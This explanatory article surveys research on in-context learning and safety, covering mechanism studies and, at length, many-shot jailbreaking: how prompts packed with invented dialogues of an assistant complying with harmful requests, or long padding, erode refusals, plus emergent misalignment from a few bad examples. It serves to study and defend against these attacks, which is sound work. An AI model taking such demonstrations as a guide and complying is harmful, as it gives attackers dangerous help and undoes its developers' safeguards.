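# Why in-context learning is hard to make safe: how models learn from prompt demonstrations, and what is not understood

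## What is in-context learning, and why is it a safety problem?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or a way of behaving from the text in its prompt, without further training. Suppose a user types "bread → pain", "river → rivière" and "cheese → fromage" on separate lines, followed by "window →". A large language model will continue with "fenêtre". The user never mentioned French or translation, and if the examples had paired each word with its English plural, the same model would have answered "windows".

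Each completed line in such a prompt is a demonstration, or shot, and a prompt with several of them is a few-shot prompt. Demonstrations let one model do many jobs that each used to need a separately trained system. The safety problem arises because demonstrations can also show things that the model's developers did not want it to do.

### How a language model works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, has 175 billion weights.

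Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text (300 billion tokens for GPT-3), and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Millière (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that a base model given a bare question will often repeat it or produce variations on it. It also has no particular tendency to refuse a dangerous request, because pretraining trains it only to produce plausible continuations.

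In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They then usually collect human judgements about which of several responses is best, train a second network to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model's weights so that its responses score well. The resulting model follows instructions without demonstrations and declines harmful requests. The weights then stay fixed unless the developers resume training. A user's prompt does not change them, so each new conversation starts from the same weights.

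So the model must hold whatever it gets from the three French lines in its activations rather than its weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token while the model runs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each token's list is 12,288 numbers long.

A layer has two parts. The attention heads, of which GPT-3 has 96 per layer, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one: a head scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. The feedforward layer, which many papers call an MLP, then transforms each token's activation separately, without looking at the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on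 the internals of models, link feedforward layers with the recall of facts. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

new activation = old activation + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward layer

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can calculate what a single attention head contributed, remove it, or replace it. The model has to produce "fenêtre" from the activation of the prompt's last token, and only attention heads can bring information about the earlier lines to that position, which narrows the search for a mechanism.

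### The term and its two measures

GPT-2 had already shown the behaviour, but the name comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning", the model uses those skills to adapt to a single prompt while processing it. A footnote left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one seen in training, and researchers have argued about this ever since.

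The term "in-context learning" now covers any case where material in the prompt makes a model better at a behaviour, or leads it to adopt one, without changing the model's weights. Adoption matters for safety because a model that starts answering harmful questions after seeing demonstrations may already have been able to answer them and only stopped refusing. Instructions, corrections and worked reasoning in a prompt can also have these effects, but researchers have studied demonstrations most.

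There are two common ways to measure in-context learning, and they are easy to confuse. One is accuracy on few-shot tasks. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the same tasks with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one demonstration, and with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window, the longest text the model can take in. The window was 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

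| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation (BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions, answered from memory) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

The gains vary by task. On WebQuestions, demonstrations nearly tripled GPT-3's score, lifting it above the 37.4% scored by T5-11B, a smaller model whose weights were fine-tuned for the task. On Winograd, they made no clear difference. On LAMBADA, a single demonstration lowered the score, perhaps because the model needs several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. The zero-shot prompts also used a different format, which makes the scores harder to compare.

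The other measure needs no tasks. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context, and the size of that advantage can serve as a general measure of in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) subtracted the model's loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. In fully trained models, the loss was about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units) lower at the 500th token. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the extra 450 tokens of context raise the probability of the right token by roughly half, on a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it does not depend on which tasks are selected,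 but they acknowledge that it cannot isolate a particular behaviour.

The measures do not track each other well. Brown and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from demonstrations, whereas the drop of 0.4 nats was nearly the same across many model sizes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 models. The heads that most affected few-shot accuracy had little effect on the loss measure, and another group of heads showed the opposite pattern. They recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot performance. Few-shot performance matters more for safety because the worry is about particular behaviours, and explaining the general fall in loss may do little to explain why a model stops refusing.

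### How to test an explanation of the mechanism

A mechanistic explanation identifies the components that produce a behaviour and what each passes to the next. For the French prompt, it might identify the heads that detect the relation between the two columns and the later components that apply it to "window". Outputs alone cannot confirm such an explanation, because two models can give identical answers by different computations. Barez and colleagues therefore count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and intervenes on them to show cause and effect.

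The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues "knocked out" attention heads by running the model without them. Setting a head's output to zero is crude because zero is not a neutral value for the network, and it may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Yin and Steinhardt instead replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts, a method called mean ablation. As a comparison, they also disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, because losing enough heads makes a model worse whichever ones they are.

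Activation patching, which replaces a model's activations with ones from another prompt, lets researchers ask more specific questions than ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations overwritten by the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching a component that carries only the information that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a place, makes no difference because the two prompts agree on those points, whereas ablation would disturb all of this information at once.

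For in-context learning, the natural second prompt is one whose demonstrations no longer illustrate the task. Yin and Steinhardt made such prompts by shuffling the answers. They then replaced one attention head's activation with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. A large recovery is evidence that the head carries information about the task.

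Putting intact activations into a spoiled run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting spoiled activations into an intact run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, spoiling only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the behaviour needs both heads, restoring just one does not bring it back, but spoiling either breaks it.

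Real models do contain backup components of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. They cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only about 30% of the original component's contribution. They also warn that a patching result supports claims only about the kinds of prompt used in the experiment. This is a problem for safety work, which is often most concerned with prompts nobody has tried.

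### Why an unknown mechanism is a safety problem

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the problem. This research agenda sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 open questions, and in-context learning is the first challenge. Developers do their safety training and most of their testing before they release a model. In-context learning happens afterwards, every time somebody sends a prompt, and the prompt may contain material unlike anything the developers tried. If nobody knows how that material changes a model's behaviour, nobody can confidently predict how much the behaviour will change. In-context learning might bring out dangerous capabilities that testing missed, or get around safeguards. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, a long prompt full of demonstrations of an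 assistant complying with harmful requests leads the model to comply too.

More testing does not answer the argument, because any test covers only a sample of possible prompts. Anwar and colleagues compare language models with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where confidence in safety depends heavily on understanding the physics. Their claim is about assurance, meaning evidence that a system is safe. A model might behave well under every prompt anyone will ever write, but its developers would still have poor grounds for saying so.

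Others had made parts of this case earlier. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long context. Millière made the stronger argument that developers cannot easily restrain models' capacity to adapt to whatever is in the prompt without making the models worse, because that capacity is what makes them useful. Anwar and colleagues cite him but put less emphasis on this trade-off than on how little is understood about in-context learning. They hope that a better understanding of how training choices affect in-context learning would let developers adjust its strength. There is a separate dispute over whether developers must understand the mechanism before they can build defences.

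Two families of theory were competing when the agenda appeared. On one, the model matches the prompt to patterns or tasks that it absorbed in pretraining. On the other, in-context learning is mesa-optimisation: the trained model itself runs an optimisation process, with an objective of its own, on the data in the prompt. Anwar and colleagues considered both incomplete, and closed their discussion with eight questions, which in condensed form are:

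1. Can either theory, pattern-matching or mesa-optimisation, stretch to cover everything that models do in context?
2. How does in-context learning resemble and differ from other kinds of learning, given that models also respond to feedback, explanations and patterns of reasoning?
3. Which learning algorithms can a transformer carry out within a prompt: gradient descent, or faster methods as well?
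4. Which simplified experimental settings are close enough to real language and still simple enough to analyse?
5. How wide a range of functions can a prompt make a fixed model compute, and how does this depend on architecture, training data and training objective?
6. Can the study of model internals yield a general account, including why performance varies with the task and the style of prompt?
7. Which properties of large text collections cause in-context learning to appear?
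8. How do the choices made in pretraining and post-training affect it, and can developers use them to strengthen or weaken it?

The evidence available in 2024 was thin. Much of the support for mesa-optimisation came from transformers solving artificial problems such as linear regression. Anwar and colleagues thought these problems were too simple for the findings to be safely generalised to language models. Studies of real language models mostly examined one type of task at a time and tightly restricted the prompt.

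## How strongly do demonstrations change a safety-trained model?

GPT-3's context window rarely had room for more than 100 demonstrations. During 2023 the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, so a prompt could hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used these longer prompts to measure how models respond to demonstrations of an assistant doing things the models' developers trained them not to do. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later studies still start from their measurements.

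### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, but ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. They used three sets of questions: harmful requests in four categories, yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and ordinary questions, such as one about buying a guitar. The ordinary questions followed demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user. They used Claude 2.0 to classify responses to the harmful requests as refusals or potentially harmful answers, and it classified about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled examples correctly.

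These are the shares of harmful responses that Claude 2.0 gave to the harmful requests:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

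In Anil and colleagues' tests, the number of demonstrations needed to change a model's behavior depended on the behavior. Their summary for Claude 2.0, that the attack does not work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256, slightly oversimplifies the results. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its responses after about 8 demonstrations and in more than 90% after 256. On the personality questions, around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Harmful requests were the hardest case. The researchers saw no plateau in the attack's success rate on these requests in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rate for discrimination had almost stopped rising by then.

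A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. With 128 demonstrations in the prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The HarmBench paper had tested other attacks on this model, and the most successful reached 2%. The demonstrations had to be sent through the programming interface, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

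Anil and colleagues also varied the topic of the demonstrations, since an attacker may have no examples of what they want. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, though success still rose with the number of demonstrations. Varied demonstrations therefore seem to convey something general, like "this assistant answers everything", that narrow ones do not.

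### The power law

Success rates are a blunt instrument when success is rare. Claude 2.0 gave no harmful responses about violence with 4 demonstrations and none with 16, but the probability of such a response may have changed a great deal in between. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gave to a specific harmful answer, and found that it followed a simple law:

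average of −log P(harmful answer, given n demonstrations) = C × n^(−a) + K

The left side is a loss in nats, averaged over many questions and many sets of demonstrations, so a lower value means a likelier harmful answer. On the right:

- n is the number of demonstrations.
- C is the starting difficulty. If K is zero, C is simply the value with one demonstration. On a plot with logarithmic axes the law then becomes a straight line, and C sets its height, which is why researchers call it the intercept.
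- a is the exponent, the steepness of that line. It measures how fast added demonstrations reduce the difficulty.
- K is a floor that no number of demonstrations can get below. If K were 2 nats, the probability of the harmful answer could never rise above e^(−2), or about 14%, on a geometric average.

In an invented example with K = 0, C = 8 and a = 0.5, the difficulty with one demonstration is 8 nats, a probability of about 0.03%. With 64 demonstrations, it is 8 ÷ √64 = 1 nat, a probability of about 37%.

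If the developers double the starting difficulty to C = 16, the model reaches 1 nat when √n = 16, which takes 256 demonstrations, four times as many. If they instead leave C at 8 and halve the exponent to 0.25, the model reaches 1 nat when the fourth root of n is 8, which takes 4,096 demonstrations. The longest prompts in the 2024 experiments used roughly 340 tokens per demonstration. At that length, 256 demonstrations fill about 87,000 tokens and 4,096 fill about 1.4 million.

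With K = 0, reaching 1 nat takes C^(1/a) demonstrations. Doubling C multiplies that number by a constant, whereas halving a squares it, and as a approaches zero the number grows without limit. For a given window, a large enough increase in C can protect as well as a reduction in a (C = 64 would also have required 4,096 demonstrations), so Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a bounded context. But that protection fails once the window grows long enough, or if someone combines the demonstrations with another jailbreak that lowers the intercept again. The safety training they tested mostly raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged.

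The law does not translate directly into success rates. For a yes/no question, the harmful answer is a single word, and its probability is close to the chance that the model misbehaves. When a request needed paragraphs of text, the researchers summed the negative log-probabilities of every token in one particular answer, and the totals ran to hundreds of nats. A model may comply most of the time and still give that exact wording a tiny probability, because there are many other ways to comply.

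Within those limits, the exponent was similar for all four categories of harmful request, and changing the format of the dialogue shifted the intercept but had little effect on the exponent. But larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of misbehaving.

This may not hold for every task. A formula whose exponent does not depend on model size accurately fitted an older family of models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same formula failed on the psychopathy questions. So some of the measurements support the worry that better in-context learners are easier to jailbreak, but this is not a general law.

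### Does a shared law mean a shared mechanism?

Anil and colleagues found a law of the same form for harmless tasks, using six sets of questions that included trivia, logic and common-sense reasoning. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, suggests that in-context learning explains the jailbreak and would also explain why larger models are often more susceptible.

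The jailbreak is by definition a case of in-context learning. It may also rely on the same internal components as learning from harmless examples. If so, developers would struggle to remove the vulnerability without also damaging the model's ability to learn from those examples. Anil and colleagues state this conditionally, and describe the shared form as only "some evidence" of related mechanisms.

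The shared power law is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The comparison is loose, because Anil and colleagues measured the harmless tasks on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and the harmful requests on Claude 2.0 after post-training. Power laws also appear in very different systems. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports one for models that process video, whose error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the examples in one experiment, an exponent of about 0.09. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) reports exponents of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for a sparse version of it and 0.43 for decision trees. Models can therefore follow power laws and still learn at very different speeds, and Anil and colleagues themselves derived the law from two different simplified mechanisms.

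Averaging can even produce a power law that no single case follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) is about repeated attempts at the same problem, not demonstrations. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, because the set included enough problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeded.

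Anil and colleagues also average over many questions, so the same thing could happen there. They report that a modified law with an extra fitted constant m, C × (1 + n/m)^(−a) + K, describes some of their data better, especially when n is small. The average would have exactly this form if the difficulty of each question fell exponentially towards the floor at its own rate, and those rates followed a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail). This doesn't show that individual questions behave that way, but the fitted curve alone cannot rule it out. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a belief-updating account that instead predicts an S-shaped shift in behaviour.

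The curves for harmful tasks have the shape a researcher would have predicted from the harmless tasks alone, which makes it less plausible that refusal breaks down through a special process with its own threshold. To show that harmful and harmless demonstrations work through some of the same components, somebody would have to disable the components that a model uses for harmless demonstrations and see whether the harmful ones also lose their effect.

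### Long prompts can weaken safety without harmful demonstrations

A prompt with 200 demonstrations is also very long, and length by itself affects how a model responds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of context. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests that models had refused when asked directly. They then filled the context with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text, and had GPT-4o judge the responses.

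Harmless questions and answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones did, and often more on the Llama models. Meaningless text also weakened them. When the researchers fitted different numbers of demonstrations into prompts of the same length, success depended mainly on prompt length rather than the number of demonstrations. They also found no consistent advantage for varied topics. They suggest this may differ from the 2024 result because they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new demonstrations.

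Unlike the power law, the curves also had a dip. Success typically peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length.

Most of these comparisons, however, included an instruction designed to undermine the model's safety training. With an ordinary instruction, the models largely resisted, and their refusals weakened mainly as prompts approached the longest lengths tested. Kim and colleagues were therefore mostly measuring how prompt length affects a model that has also been given an instruction meant to weaken its safety training.

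Other studies found similar effects, though less consistently. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long, harmless context made harmful requests more likely to succeed on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models, and that the request's position in the prompt mattered. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) summarises results from LongSafety, a benchmark on which models became less safe as inputs grew longer and targeted training only partly corrected this. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps. Padding of 1,000 to 200,000 tokens made some of them refuse more often and others less often at the same length. Earlier safety evaluations used short prompts, so they would have missed shifts in either direction.

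Length alone cannot explain everything in the 2024 data, such as a model starting to insult people who ask about guitars. The failed attempt to elicit deception with demonstrations of discrimination is a rough control, because Claude 2.0 still refused even though those prompts contained as many demonstrations as the successful ones. At least two effects seem to be involved. Demonstrations can lead a model to adopt the behaviour they show, and a long context can make its refusals less reliable whatever the context contains. Harmless questions and answers may have both effects to some degree, since they also show an assistant that answers every question.

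Kim and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-trained version. In the base model, harmful demonstrations raised the rate of harmful answers and harmless ones did not, as one would expect from ordinary in-context learning. After instruction training, harmful demonstrations had less effect and harmless ones had more. Post-training had apparently reduced the vulnerability that the developers knew about and created another. Kim and colleagues do not know why, and they did not examine the models' internals.

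### How vulnerable are current models?

The evidence on newer models is patchy, and research on many-shot attacks still tends to use old ones. For example, the models in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested ten OpenAI models. Plain harmful questions and answers had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.4, while a reframed set of ten examples succeeded on 24% of HarmBench requests. In a wider survey, six of the models resisted every attempt. Polyakov and Kuznetsov infer from the 0% that developers have hardened frontier models against plain demonstrations. That may be right, but their prompts contained only a handful of demonstrations, which did not work on Claude 2.0 either, so the result does not show what hundreds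 would do.

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tried the same kind of short prompt on two Google models. On a sample of HarmBench requests, compliance rose from 3% for direct requests to 80% with the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 0% to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had only 30 requests, so the uncertainty is wide (63% to 91% for Flash-Lite with the prompt). Addagada calls the comparison with GPT-5.4 only indicative because the requests and the judge were different. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

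An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the responses are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the same responses in several ways. Attacks in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by keywords, and 2.7% when a language model judged the responses against stricter instructions. That gap is larger than most of the differences between models that people draw conclusions from, so the 31% for Claude 2.0 and the 24% for GPT-5.4 are not good evidence of a trend.

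Developers also publish their own safety assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. None of these broad judgements about alignment measures how many demonstrations it would take to undo a model's refusals.

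Tests of a finished product measure more than the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, so a blocked request does not show that the model would have refused it. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the 2024 measurements on any model they choose, because fitting the power law requires the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because they could not get these probabilities.

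## What does a model take from its demonstrations?

Success rates show that demonstrations change a model's behaviour, but not what the model picks up from them. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". The model could pick up any of four things:

- the format: a review, then a one-word verdict
- the set of possible answers: "positive" and "negative"
- the rule that links input to output: praise gets "positive" and complaints get "negative"
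- the character of the speaker: a competent critic, say, or somebody who gets everything wrong

When a prompt shows an assistant complying with harmful requests, the risk depends on whether the model takes a format, a rule or a character from the examples. A model that copied only the format could still refuse. One that learned a rule would comply with any request the rule covers, and one that adopted a character might behave badly on subjects the examples didn't include.

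### Do the answers have to be right?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong answers in a prompt's demonstrations hardly matter, although wrong answers in a training set normally do obvious damage. The researchers gave six models 16 demonstrations at a time, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and replaced the answers with random picks from the possible ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model.

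Other changes did more harm. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when models predicted answers in the usual way, but had almost no effect under an alternative method that measures how likely the input is given each answer. Models shown only inputs or only answers did about as well as models shown no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned the rule in pretraining, and that the demonstrations supplied the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

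That conclusion was too general. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line for each of 17 datasets, relating accuracy to the share of correct answers in the demonstrations. In their set-up, the average slope was 0.309, so making half the answers wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where the accuracy gap between all-correct and all-wrong answers reached 80 points. It was lowest on tasks where the models barely beat guessing. Wrong answers do little harm to a model that has learned nothing from correct ones, so averaging over such tasks makes the rule look less important than it is.

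Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested what models do when demonstrations conflict with pretraining. They flipped the demonstration labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, and scored the models against the true labels. A model that follows the flipped rule should score below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model fell to about chance, while text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model had to work out the rule from the demonstrations.

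*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) proposes a theoretical explanation in which smaller models rely mainly on the most important features of the data, while larger models use more features and are therefore more sensitive to noisy examples.

Instruction training made Google's PaLM better at learning a new rule from demonstrations, and it strengthened the model's tendency to use the rule it already knew even more. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version, learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did. But when every answer in the demonstrations was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never dropped below chance. Other instruction training may not have the same effect, since text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels even though OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions.

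An example of an assistant helping with a harmful request is a little like a flipped label, because it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the comparison holds, the models that learn best from prompts should also be the easiest to lead away from their safety training, as Anil and colleagues saw in the Claude 2.0 family. But labeling reviews is very different from refusing a request, so the comparison needs to be tested on refusals.

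### What do models learn from examples of compliance?

Demonstrations of harmful compliance could teach "the assistant complies" or, more narrowly, "the assistant complies with harmful requests". Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated these by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, in which an assistant helps with an ordinary request. They compared three hypotheses:

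- Total count: only the number of compliant examples matters, whatever the requests are about.
- Harmful count: only the harmful examples matter, because the model already helps with ordinary requests and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- Joint count: both kinds matter, and harmless examples either add to the effect of harmful ones (amplification) or weaken it (dilution).

Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks, with two random draws of demonstrations for each query. They used a classifier to label each response as a refusal or not.

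The results mostly contradicted the total-count hypothesis. With the total held fixed, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3.1 and Gemma 4 generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Demonstrations of either kind had little effect on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for GPT-OSS too, but could not when the harmless examples were rewrites of the harmful requests.

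To decide between the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ × log(harmless examples + 1)

P is the probability that the model complies, and P ÷ (1 − P) is the odds of compliance. β₂ is zero if only harmful examples matter, negative if there is dilution, and positive if there is amplification. The last column below shows how adding 31 harmless examples changes the odds, calculated from the fitted β₂.

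| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Harmless examples roughly halved the odds of compliance for Llama and Gemma. Compliance followed similar trends whether the harmless examples came from everyday chat, questions that only sound unsafe, or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. The models were therefore responding to the harmfulness of the requests, not just their topic or style.

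Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the character of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. They did not test this, and a model that only tracked the share of harmful examples might behave the same way. The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to draw conclusions from. Its p-value is 0.011, but the regression pools about 42,000 responses to the same 1,404 queries, and responses to the same query are unlikely to be independent.

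The dilution in Llama is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless questions and answers weakened the model's refusals. The conflict could come from the instruction they used to undermine safety training or from the length of some of their prompts, but nobody has yet varied both in one experiment.

Training also changes the effect of harmless examples. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo that its developers published from successive stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. It reduced β₂ to −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and β₂ remained so after a final stage of reinforcement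 learning. The preference optimisation stage removed the amplifying effect in this model, but the comparison doesn't show whether the training method or its data was responsible, and it covers only one model family.

The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, models other than GPT-OSS complied most when the harmful examples came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Harmful examples in the middle had about as little effect as harmful examples at the start, which suggests that the effect depends on having some of them near the final request. The power law for many-shot jailbreaking has no term for order, so it can't account for this effect.

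Models can also copy the format of the demonstrations while refusing the request. When every demonstrated response began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals the same way. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama still copied the format most of the time, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused. Refusal in Gemma seems to replace the whole response, whereas in Llama, whether the model copies the format is largely separate from whether it refuses.

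### Can a few bad examples change unrelated answers?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it in models fine-tuned on data such as insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper by Nikita Afonin and colleagues, found that examples in a prompt can also cause it. Given 16 narrow examples, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Using a larger model or having it reason explicitly did not reliably prevent this.

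Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. As they predicted, models gave misaligned answers more often when instructed to put the context first, and less often when instructed to put safety first. But this is a weak test, because any model that follows instructions would probably respond the same way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what "following the context" involves. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, identically worded but presented either as an assistant's responses or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it 64 broad questions, on subjects such as wishes and philosophy. The model gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time when the harmful answers were presented as documents, and about 30 percentage points more often when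 they were presented as an assistant's responses. The gap remained when the researchers dropped every question close to finance, physical risk or medicine.

Gemini gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained bad behaviour and presented it as something to continue. Asking it to continue in the style of the harmful finance documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents produced none.

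Some models' answers depended on who appeared to be speaking. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when asked to continue a history of its own bad financial advice, but less than 2% of the time when the same text appeared as the output of a tool. Gemini followed the examples in both cases.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents, so this weakness is specific to particular models. In Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect faded in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking becomes more effective with more examples, so the two effects may not share a mechanism.

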